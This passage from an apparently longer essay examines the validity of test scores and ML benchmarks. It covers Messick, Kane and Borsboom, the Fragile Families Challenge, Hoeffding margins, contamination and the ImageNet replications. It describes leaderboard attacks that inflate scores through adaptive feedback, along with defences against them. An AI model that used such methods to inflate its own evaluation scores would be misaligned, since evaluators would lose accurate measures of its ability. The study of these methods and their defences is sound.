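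### Messick and Kane: an argument for an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, made this idea central to his 1989 account of validity. His later restatement, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), treats validity as a property of what the scores mean, not of the test, and extends it to the actions that people base on the scores.

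Messick names two main ways an interpretation can go wrong. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the scores depend partly on something other than the construct. For example, a history exam written in difficult English underestimates how much history poor readers know. If a reading test uses a famous passage, pupils who already know it get marks that are too high. Contamination inflates a language model's score in the same way. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity, which many of his critics thought went too far.

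Michael Kane turned this account into a procedure, most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Whoever proposes an interpretation writes out every inference between the test-taker's answers and the conclusion, along with the assumptions behind each one. Other people can then check whether the argument is complete and its assumptions plausible. Kane regards a vague interpretation as invalid, just like one with doubtful assumptions. If a developer says only that a high score proves a model is "smart", the claim is too vague to validate.

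### Borsboom: a cause of the score

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise, whether or not anybody has written an argument about it. Correlation is not enough. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but it is not a valid measure of reading ability, because reading better doesn't make children's feet grow.

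On this view, a test can be valid even if nobody has evidence that it is. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) welcome this result in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, because they want to separate whether a test measures what people intend from whether anyone has good evidence that it does and whether people ought to use it. An IQ test's benefits to society, for example, don't make it a better measure of intelligence. They admit that their definition is awkward for educational testing, since most school exams measure a mixture of knowledge from different fields and it is hard to name one attribute behind the marks, but they don't think this is a reason to relax it.

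### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that people who test large language models should go back to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. Borsboom's definition requires the attribute being tested to exist inside the model, and Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave much as people do when they reason. Researchers have found mechanisms inside language models for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but that is far from finding one for reasoning. Messick and Kane avoid the problem of existence, but Freiesleben objects that they offer little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network.

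Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, the network that psychologists have tested most. Its lowest level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The next level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning and working memory, and the top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations among them. Researchers would write down the network before making any benchmark. They would then build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a weighted score for reasoning, and check across many models whether this score is related to the scores for other capabilities as the theory requires. For example, it should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.

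Some studies suggest that language models can do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which does not fit the theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks before the theory, because benchmark design is still immature, but allows that reasoning may relate to other capabilities differently in models than in people. Researchers can at least collect plenty of data, since running dozens more benchmarks on the same model is much easier than getting the same people to sit dozens of tests.

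A strong reply comes from Borsboom and colleagues, who argued long before anyone tested a chatbot that correlations, however large, don't establish what a test measures. If twenty models differed mainly in how many exam questions they had memorised, those that had memorised more would do better on most of the benchmarks, and the correlations might look much as the network predicts even if none of the models could reason. Freiesleben answers that if an ability does cause the scores, the scores will correlate, so a good fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. This is fair, but people who hear that a model can reason expect the evidence to do more than meet a necessary condition.

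The causal account may also be easier to test in neural networks than in people. Researchers made GraphCast's simulated cyclones stronger or weaker by adjusting one internal pattern, whereas psychologists can't adjust a student's reasoning in this way to see how exam marks change. Finding such a pattern for reasoning in a language model would let researchers test Borsboom's second condition directly.

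A defender of Kane could reply that many users don't need the construct. A hospital may only want to know whether a model will summarise its discharge letters accurately. It has to justify generalising from the letters it tested to next month's, but it can do that without deciding what reasoning is. When a claim does concern reasoning, a network can serve as one of the argument's assumptions. Freiesleben largely accepts this, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Hood's *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (2009) compared Borsboom's and Messick's concepts in light of scientific realism. In their joint article, Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Hood in treating the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, because the first concerns what validity is and the second how people can establish it.

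Borrowing a network from psychology raises a further problem. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how abilities go together in people. An employer who learns that an applicant reasons well can therefore expect a good deal else to be true of the applicant, but nobody knows in advance whether the same regularities hold in language models. Freiesleben defends starting from the human theory because it keeps the word "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning. That is a good reason to use the theory as a first hypothesis, but it doesn't justify relying on its predictions before testing them on models. Some psychologists would rather drop networks altogether. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, recommends judging theories by how well they explain, but there are still few explanatory theories of language models to judge.

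### A measurement plus assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the argument-based account as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores M(F) of a set of models F, together with a list of assumptions A, imply the inference I that someone wants to draw. For a classical model such as the pendulum formula, a theory supplies many of the assumptions, but with a benchmark almost every assumption needs separate support. If one of them is false, the inference may still be true, but the scores no longer give a reason to believe it.

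Researchers first state the inference they want to draw from the scores, including how far it is meant to reach. They then list conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They may have to repeat these steps several times, since the narrower inference has conditions of its own. Kane compares such an argument to a bridge with several spans, which becomes unusable if any one of them collapses. It therefore makes sense to examine the weakest part of the argument first, even if more evidence is available about a stronger part.

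Freiesleben and Zezulka break long inferences into five kinds of step and give conditions for each. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so weaker ones are sometimes enough.

**Generalisation** is the step from the score on the items used to the expected score on further items from the same source. For a model f and n test items, the measured error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

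where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. What researchers want to know is the average penalty over an endless supply of such items. The measured error is a good estimate of it if the test items are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from a single distribution, and if there are enough of them. Mathematicians can then calculate how large the gap is likely to be.

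**Extrapolation** extends the claim to other benchmarks, data or conditions. It requires performance to stay much the same on related problems and on data from other sources, and scores on one measure of success to be informative about scores on others. Sometimes only part of a result carries over. On ImageNet, the photo-classification contest, the models' ranking has held up much better on other sets of images than their error rates have. This supports claims about which model is better but not about how often it will be right.

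**Conceptualisation** is the step from the benchmarks to the task or ability they are said to represent, such as image classification in general. The learning problem has to contain the essentials of the task, the data has to represent its classes, and the scoring rule has to reflect success. Researchers support this step more with conceptual argument than with further scores. ImageNet's scoring rule, for instance, accepts an answer if the official label is among the model's five guesses. Suppose a photograph of a dog in a street has the label "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, although its guesses seem to fit the picture better.

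Freiesleben and Zezulka take two further conditions from Kane for a claim about a hidden ability, such as legal reasoning. There must be a plausible theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and the test must sample the behaviour that the theory connects with the ability. Cronbach and Meehl's network would belong here, as part of A.

**Predictability** is the step from the best score a group of models achieved to the best score any model could achieve. This step makes the conclusion about the world as well as the models. It requires models varied enough, and data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to that limit. The researchers must also have measured the relevant facts.

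**Decision** leads from a score to an action through a rule such as "use the forecasting model with the lowest error". The rule has to reflect the good and bad consequences of acting on it, treat different groups fairly, and cause no harm to the wider system compared with other rules. A sound interpretation of a score doesn't guarantee any of this. For example, the model with the lowest average error in forecasting wind may be a poor choice for an electricity company that loses most of its money on a few unexpectedly calm days.

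### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 a group of social scientists held a contest that tests this scheme well, because the models did badly and a very large conclusion was tempting. They used the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, a survey designed to represent births to unmarried parents in large US cities. The study had followed 4,242 families through six interviews over 15 years and recorded 12,942 features (separate pieces of information) about each family. Contestants had to predict at least one of six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, perseverance (which psychologists call "grit"), and whether the household had suffered material hardship in the past year.

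The organisers received 160 submissions, some based on conventional statistics and others on machine learning. They scored each one by comparing its squared errors with those of a very lazy method, which predicts the average of the training data for everybody:

score = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the baseline scores 0. The best submissions scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether the child's main carer had been laid off.

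These scores are even less impressive in ordinary units. A score of 0.19 means that the best model's squared error was 81% of the lazy method's. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so its typical error was only 10% smaller. If the lazy method typically missed a teenager's grade average by 0.70 points, the best model would miss it by 0.63. For lay-off, the typical error was about 1.5% smaller.

The natural conclusion is that life outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as the intended inference and examine each step towards it.

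There is good evidence that the scores generalise, because the organisers computed them on data from the latest round of interviews, which was not yet public, so nobody could have fitted a model to it. The ranking is less reliable. When researchers repeatedly drew new test sets at random from the evaluation data, the winner changed more than half the time for grades and nearly a quarter of the time for grit. This is the reverse of ImageNet, where the ranking was more dependable than the error rates. The exact order of the submissions hardly matters for this inference, since they all did poorly.

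Extrapolation is more doubtful. Scores were low for all six outcomes, and other researchers have had limited success in predicting reoffending, early death and long-term unemployment. But Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties by Zheng and Cheng (2025), in which predictions of hourly wages reached 0.53 on the same scale, although total income and employment status remained hard to predict. They also cite a study that reports high accuracy in predicting which students will drop out.

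The phrase "life outcomes" creates a problem of conceptualisation. The organisers used established measures of each outcome, but grades, wages and deaths have little in common, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally predictable. The families were also poorer and more marginalised than the US population, with less settled lives, and the children were fifteen, a volatile age. All this makes the challenge a hard case, so its results are a poor basis for a claim about everybody.

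### Three reasons for a poor prediction

The largest gap is in the step to predictability. Write Y for a child's outcome, X for everything the survey recorded about the family, and Z for everything relevant that it didn't record. The expected squared error of a model f is then the sum of three terms:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X, Z)] + E[Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The first term is chance, the variation that would remain among children who were alike in every relevant respect. The second is missing information, the variation from things the survey left out. The third is imperfect learning, the gap between the model and the best possible predictor that uses only X, which statisticians call the Bayes-optimal model. "Life outcomes are unpredictable" means that the first term is large. The contest measured only the total of the three terms, which for the best model of grades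 was about 81% of the lazy method's error, so the score can't be used to tell how much each term contributed.

The 160 submissions give some reason to think that imperfect learning was not the main problem, since so many attempts with different methods would probably have found any strong and simple pattern, though they might have missed a complicated one. The survey had 12,942 features for only 4,242 families, and the organisers had to divide those families into training and test sets. With so many features, a model easily finds patterns that are not there. Even if no feature had anything to do with grades, about 13 would pass a significance test that lets through one useless feature in a thousand. Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complex ones, which could mean that there was little more to find or that there were too few families for anyone to find it.

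Researchers had to go beyond the contest data and interview people to learn what information was missing. Lundberg and colleagues (2024), whose work Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some errors came from facts that the survey had measured too coarsely or recorded wrongly, and others came from facts that the survey had left out. One girl had better grades than predicted, and the interviewers traced this to strong support from people outside her immediate family, which no feature described. In other cases something had happened after the survey interviews, so no questionnaire at the time could have included it.

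These findings count against the large conclusion, because better questions could presumably reduce the first two kinds of error. The later events count somewhat in its favour, at least for predictions made years ahead. But 40 interviews can't show how much of the total error came from each source. It is also easier to explain a girl's good grades afterwards than to predict them. Perhaps many children with the same support did no better than expected. To find out, researchers would have to add a question about that support to the next survey and see whether the predictions improve.

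Freiesleben and Zezulka accept a narrower claim: many individual life outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but predictions from typically available data are very likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups. The claim does not concern the limits of prediction in principle, but it is still useful to a government that wants to use such predictions to allocate help. Officials may give up on policies that would work if they wrongly believe that outcomes are unpredictable, or send help to the wrong families if they wrongly believe the opposite. Freiesleben and Zezulka advise them to expect low average accuracy and large groups for whom the models consistently fail.

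### What a low score can show

If one submission had predicted grades almost perfectly on the unseen data, that would have shown that grades were predictable from the survey for families like these, even if the other 159 had failed. Low scores can't prove the opposite, however many there are, because the next method might succeed. But they can make it less likely that grades are predictable, especially when many people who wanted to win tried different methods and all failed.

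The same caution applies when a language model does badly. Any of Cronbach and Meehl's three explanations of a failed prediction may apply: the benchmark may not measure the ability, the theory linking the ability to these questions may be wrong, or something may have gone wrong in the testing. Messick's poor readers illustrate the first. A model that solves a mathematics problem but writes the answer in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise gets a mark that understates its mathematical ability. If the marks rise when someone changes only the required format, the format was partly responsible for the low score. If they stay low through many such changes, and with questions from several independent sources, it becomes more reasonable to attribute the low marks to the model.

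A low score is most useful for challenging a specific promise. Suppose a company tells a city that its program can predict, from surveys like the Fragile Families study, which teenagers will get bad grades. The city can point out that 160 submissions to the Fragile Families Challenge barely did better than guessing the average grade, and ask why the company's program would do better. If the company answers that its program also uses school attendance records, the challenge results don't show whether those records will help, and the city will need a new test.

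## What mathematics guarantees about a test score

Generalisation, the step from the items used to further items from the same source, is the only step in Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme that a theorem supports. The theorem requires no theory of the model, so it applies to a large language model as well as to a pendulum formula. But its guarantee holds only if the test items meet certain conditions, and those in language model benchmarks often don't.

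### Expected error and Hoeffding's inequality

The measured error R̂(f) is a model's average penalty on the n items in the test. The expected error is its average penalty over everything the source could produce:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an item drawn at random from the source, Y is its correct answer, and E means the average over all such draws. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, R(f) is the share of all possible items that the model would get wrong. Nobody can measure R(f) directly when the source is endless.

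In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far apart the two errors are likely to be. If every penalty lies between 0 and 1, then for any margin ε

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For a test score to generalise, the items must be independent of the model and drawn independently from a single source, and there must be enough of them for the margin of error to be useful.

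Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin for 95% confidence. With 1,000 items, the margin is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. If a model scores 90% on such a test, we can be 95% confident that its score over the whole source is between 85.7% and 94.3%. The other 5% is the chance of drawing items that put the test score more than 4.3 points off.

Once developers stop changing a model, it would get each possible test item either right or wrong. Imagine an urn with a ball for every item, white if the model would get it right and black if it would get it wrong. Testing the model on 1,000 random items amounts to drawing 1,000 balls and counting the black ones. The share of black balls drawn is an estimate of the model's error rate on all possible items, even if no one can explain why the model makes those errors.

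Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. A test of 30 contest problems has a margin of 25 points, while MMLU's 14,042 questions would give a margin of 1.1 points if they met the conditions.

Most people who report margins instead use the normal approximation, 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) for a score p on n items. At 90% on 1,000 items, it gives 1.9 points. This is narrower because marks vary less when nearly all the answers are right, whereas Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every score, including 50%, where marks vary most. But the normal approximation can be badly wrong on short tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 30 out of 30, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the model could never make a mistake.

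### Comparing models on the same items

A margin of error that is safe for one model is too narrow for the best of many. If 10,000 people each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the best of them will typically score about 56%, and anyone who sees only that score will think the person knows something.

The remedy is the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of k scores is misleading is at most the sum of the separate chances. For models fixed in advance, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) combines this bound with Hoeffding's inequality by multiplying the inequality's right-hand side by k. With 10,000 models and 1,000 items, the margin that covers all the models at once is 8.0 points. This is less than double the margin for one model, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

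We can often compare two models more precisely than we can measure either of them, because both answer the same questions and the luck in which questions were chosen mostly cancels out. Suppose one model scores 90% and the other 88% on the same 1,000 items. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the normal approximation gives a difference of 2 points with a margin of 2.7, so the difference could easily be luck. But suppose the models differ on only 40 items, of which the first gets 30 right and the second gets the other 10. Analyzing the results in pairs, item by item, gives the same 2-point difference with a margin of 1.2.

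### When developers learn from the scores

These calculations assume that nobody chose a model based on earlier scores on the same items. But developers routinely test a model, see the score, change something and test again.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much this can matter. Suppose one person submits 10,000 random answer sheets for the 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees the score of each. The attacker keeps the sheets that got at least half right, then fills in a final sheet by majority vote among them. The kept sheets match the answer key about 51.2% of the time, slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a final score of about 96%. The attacker has never read a question and would still get 50% on new ones. The margin of 8 points fails because the final sheet was not fixed in advance.

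An analyst can also inflate a test score without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples with random labels and 10,000 random attributes each, so that no method could predict a label more than half the time. They used half the examples for training and held back the rest for testing. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both halves, and built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the held-back half, because the analyst had also used that half to choose the attributes.

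Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-back data. When the analyst proposes a classifier, the algorithm compares the classifier's accuracy on the training half and the held-back half. If the two figures are close, it reports only the training figure, which the analyst could have worked out anyway. If they are far apart, it reports the held-back figure with random noise added. It stops answering after a set number of these noisy reports. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer got a false 63%, and still found a good classifier in a second experiment where 20 attributes did carry information.

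In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) says the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of held-back items. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the first paper in this series, reports that this is close to the best any computationally efficient method can do for arbitrary questions about the data. The proofs require cautious settings, but Dwork and colleagues used looser ones in their experiments.

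A leaderboard needs less than this, because it only has to be right about the best model so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm therefore announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Blum and Hardt tried their attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. Under the usual rules of Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, the final submission appeared much better than chance, although it was no better than chance on the other 8,000. The Ladder's score was off by no more than chance would explain. However, entrants who don't set a record don't learn how far behind they are.

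Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and reply to each submission only with "improved" or "not improved". They gave AI agents up to 50 attempts and stopped them after seven records, meaning seven replies of "improved". With 5,000 test items, the margin is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. The proof is another union bound. The agent learns about the test items only through the replies, and about 14 million sequences of replies can end in a seventh record. At most 14 million models could therefore set that record, and the margin holds for all of them, just as it would for a list fixed in advance.

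In practice, reusing test sets without any such protection seems to do surprisingly little damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public ranking in each of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, which entrants could see throughout, with a final ranking on fresh items, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately used test scores to choose settings such as the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this gained nothing in 48% of runs, nearly always because choosing without the test scores would have led to the same settings. For 20 of 24 combinations of model type and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The models' ranking barely changed if all of them were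 tuned on the test set in the same way. But each run tried only 30 settings, far fewer than someone determined to inflate a score would try.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers are mostly safe because, like the Ladder, they react only to clear improvements. Bertran and colleagues think that successful methods are too simple to capture much of a test set's quirks. They had one agent develop a model using test scores, then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The second agent came within 5% of the first one's result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

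Neither explanation is a guarantee, and the first is weaker for modern leaderboards, which report results on many tasks. A model that is unremarkable overall may still be the best at some combination of tasks, so more submissions count as records and reveal something about the test items. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the number of items needed can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, up to a ceiling. They then used a version of the voting trick to attack stored results from four language-model benchmarks. When they could see only new records in the overall score, they produced a false winner (one that ranked first on the reused items but not on held-back ones) in an average of 48.5% of trials. The rate rose to 95.2% when they could see the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten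 on every task. They leave open how often ordinary developers run into this problem.

### When the model has seen the questions

Limiting feedback doesn't help if a model has already been trained on the test. This contamination breaks the same condition as adaptive reuse but does more damage, because the model may have learned the answers. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), small models trained on public test items scored at least 85.6% on MMLU, above the 80.9% of the best model on a public leaderboard. Their scores were accurate for those items but put no limit on the error for any others.

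We can keep part of the guarantee if we know which items leaked. If 200 of 1,000 did, we can drop them and compute the score on the remaining 800, with a margin of 4.8 points. The result applies to items like those 800. If we know only that at most 200 leaked, we can work out the worst case. A model that scored 90% may have recalled all 200 and got 700 of the other 800 right, which is 87.5%. If 500 may have leaked, the worst case falls to 80%.

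Outsiders seldom know even the maximum. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems remarks that statisticians would have locked the test items in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. The surest way to restore independence is to write or collect new items after the developers have finished training the model, and keep them private until the test is over.

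### Questions without a population

An opinion pollster can draw names at random from a list of voters. Benchmark makers usually have no list of all college-level questions, so they collect what they can find or pay people to write new ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller justifies putting margins of error on such scores by assuming that the questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. The margin then describes how much the score would vary if the same people made the benchmark again in the same way. This helps in judging whether a small lead could be due to the choice of questions, but nobody can check whether a customer's question belongs to that population.

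Some users can get a stronger guarantee by sampling from a real collection of cases. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters could test it on 1,000 drawn at random from the 50,000 it sent last year. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for random samples from a finite collection, so the hospital would have a guarantee about the model's average score on all 50,000. That guarantee would not extend to next year's letters unless the hospital had reason to think they will be similar.

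Items may also come in groups. Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. In the extreme case, if 1,000 questions come in groups of ten and the model always gets a whole group right or wrong, the test has only 100 independent items, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality rises from 4.3 to 13.6 points. Real benchmarks can come close to this extreme, as Miller found that standard errors (the usual measure of a score's uncertainty) could be over three times as large once the calculation took the groups into account.

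Evaluators overlook more than groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors typically reported for language models are 40 to 60% too small. If the 1.9-point margin above were too small by the same proportion, the correct margin would be between 3.1 and 4.6 points.

### One phrasing per question

A language model may answer a question correctly in one phrasing and incorrectly in another. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a sampling problem, in which each benchmark item results from two draws, first of a question and then of a phrasing. They are willing to treat the questions as independent draws. But each question usually appears in only one phrasing, and the same few people, or the same procedure, produced all the phrasings. The phrasings therefore share a style and are not independent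 draws from the ways people would naturally ask.

Jo and Wilson write the mark on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where θᵢ is how well the model does on the question across all natural phrasings, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the phrasing in the benchmark, and εᵢ is random error. Over all natural phrasings, the shifts average out to zero by assumption. Over the phrasings of one team of writers they may not, and then the score is off by the average shift.

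Adding more questions in the same style doesn't show how a model handles other wording. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right when they are written in the tidy style of an exam, and 84% when they are in the words customers would use. A test with a million exam-style questions would give a score very close to 90%. The inequality would still be correct, because it applies only to exam-style questions. Jo and Wilson conclude that the θᵢ cannot be recovered from such a benchmark. That is right if the aim is to learn how the model handles questions however people word them, but the benchmark is enough for someone who wants to know only how it handles exam-style questions.

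Testing each question in several phrasings is a partial remedy. Ten phrasings of each of 1,000 questions don't make 10,000 independent items, because a model that doesn't know an answer will probably fail on most phrasings of that question. Jo and Wilson therefore use a clustered bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, include every phrasing of each question drawn, and calculate the average score. They repeat this many times and use the spread of the averages to measure the uncertainty. This accounts for the similarity between phrasings of the same question, but a program or a person still has to write the new phrasings, and no one knows how closely they resemble what users will type.

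### Outside the source

Even when a test meets every condition, the guarantee covers only items from the same source as the test items. If the hundred pendulums in the earlier example were drawn at random from one source, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same assurance for the formula and the constant predictor, that each will score at least 86% on further pendulums from that source. It gives no assurance about how well either would predict a 4 m pendulum.

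A source of questions can change without producing any new kind of question, because the mix can change. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's questions are easy and 10% are hard, and a model gets 98% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones right. Its overall score is 90%. A customer whose questions are half easy and half hard will get correct answers 58% of the time. The customer could have predicted this from separate scores for easy and hard questions, but only by knowing in advance that the mix of difficulty would change.

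The inequality also holds whatever the marks mean, even if the examiner gives a mark for every answer with an even number of letters. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of items, a model that always answers correctly has an expected score of 95%. A larger test would only measure that figure more precisely, and someone would still have to read the questions to find the mistakes.

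## Experiments that remake or alter the test

Researchers can check whether a model's score would hold up on other questions by changing the test and comparing the same model's scores on both versions. If the score falls on new questions of the same kind, the model may have memorised the old ones. If it falls when only a name or a number changes, the model may have relied on details that should not matter. The score can also fall because the changed test is harder, so a good experiment needs a way to rule that out.

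### ImageNet rebuilt

By 2019 researchers had spent most of a decade improving image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs, and some of the improvement might have come from fitting those photographs. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images. They gathered candidate pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals, choosing ones uploaded at around the same time. They then paid online workers to select the pictures that showed each class, using instructions close to the original ones.

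Every model did worse on the remade test, typically by 11 to 14 points. The top model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed. The top model dropped to third, the fourth-place model rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts. Write L for a model's error rate, S for the old test images, D for the source they came from, and S′ and D′ for the new images and their source:

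L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old images, the second is the difference between the sources, and the third is luck in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, luck can hardly account for more than a point. Later models lost the least, since each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If tuning were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because developers had had more chances to tune them. The difference between the sources is therefore the most likely cause. Tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which this comparison would not detect.

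Recht and colleagues built three versions of the test from the same pool of Flickr pictures to see how much the choice of pictures could matter. The versions differed only in how often the workers had agreed that a picture showed its class.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
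| At random from those that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten that workers selected most often in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers removed wrongly labelled images from all three versions of the test, but the choice of version still changed accuracy by 14 points. That is about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

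The workers had selected the original images 71% of the time, so the matched version should have been no harder than the original. Engstrom and colleagues, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), traced most of the drop to a statistical bias. Only about ten workers looked at each new image, so the measured share was a rough estimate. A raw Flickr search returns many unclear pictures, and some of them will get seven votes out of ten by luck. New images with the same measured share as the originals were therefore less clear on average. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

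So the models had probably not got worse at anything, and the new photographs were harder. This is reassuring about the researchers' honesty but not about the original accuracy figures, because a careful team tried to copy the test and changed its difficulty without noticing. A score such as "83% on ImageNet" therefore depends partly on how people chose the pictures, as well as on the model's ability to recognise objects. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, reached a similar conclusion with another rebuilt dataset, choosing the pictures by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on it. Shirali and Hardt argue that people who select pictures by looking at them favour stereotypical examples of a class, and that searching by caption mostly avoids this.

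### A dataset with nothing in common with ImageNet

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried to change as much about ImageNet as they could. Their dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, like ImageNet, but the two share no classes. ImageNot's classes are deliberately arbitrary, such as "cleats" and "batter", whereas ImageNet includes 147 categories of dog. A program chose the pictures from a huge web collection by matching captions to dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

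A classifier trained to name dog breeds has no label for "cleats", so Salaudeen and Hardt could not give the old models the new test. Instead, they trained nine network designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on ImageNot, with the same tuning budget for each. This kept the method the same but not the trained model. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 57% for AlexNet to 85% for the best design on ImageNet, and from about 40% to about 60% on ImageNot, so the best design was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet on both.

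The nine designs were milestones, and most differed clearly in accuracy, so their order was easier to preserve than the order of near-ties would be. An earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues, which also retrained models, found that accuracy on several smaller and older datasets correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy, but the ranking was less consistent. Still, ImageNot is good evidence against the idea that a decade of research had produced methods that worked only on ImageNet, and researchers who had competed on ImageNot instead might well have picked the same winners.

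### Why the order can survive when the scores do not

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If every image has difficulty 0, classifiers with skills 1.0 and 0.5 score 84% and 69%. If every image has difficulty 0.4, they score 73% and 54%. Both scores fall, and the better classifier's score falls less, as in the experiment. The order cannot change, because the difficulty is the same for both and Φ always rises.

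A stable ranking of models is enough to show that a new method improves on an old one, which is the use of ImageNet that Freiesleben and Zezulka accept. But the size of a model's lead may not carry over to a remade test. They cite work in which experts listed every correct label for each image, and the gaps between the best models shrank.

The model also implies that the order should break down when the old questions are easier for one system than for another for a reason other than skill. This was less of a danger with ImageNet, because competitors mostly trained on the same pictures. Developers of language models each gather their own training data, so the test may be in one developer's data but not in another's. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, note that when other researchers rebuilt MMLU to keep out contaminated questions, the scores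 fell and the ranking changed. Language models therefore may not keep their order on a new test as the ImageNet systems did.

### Fresh questions for language models

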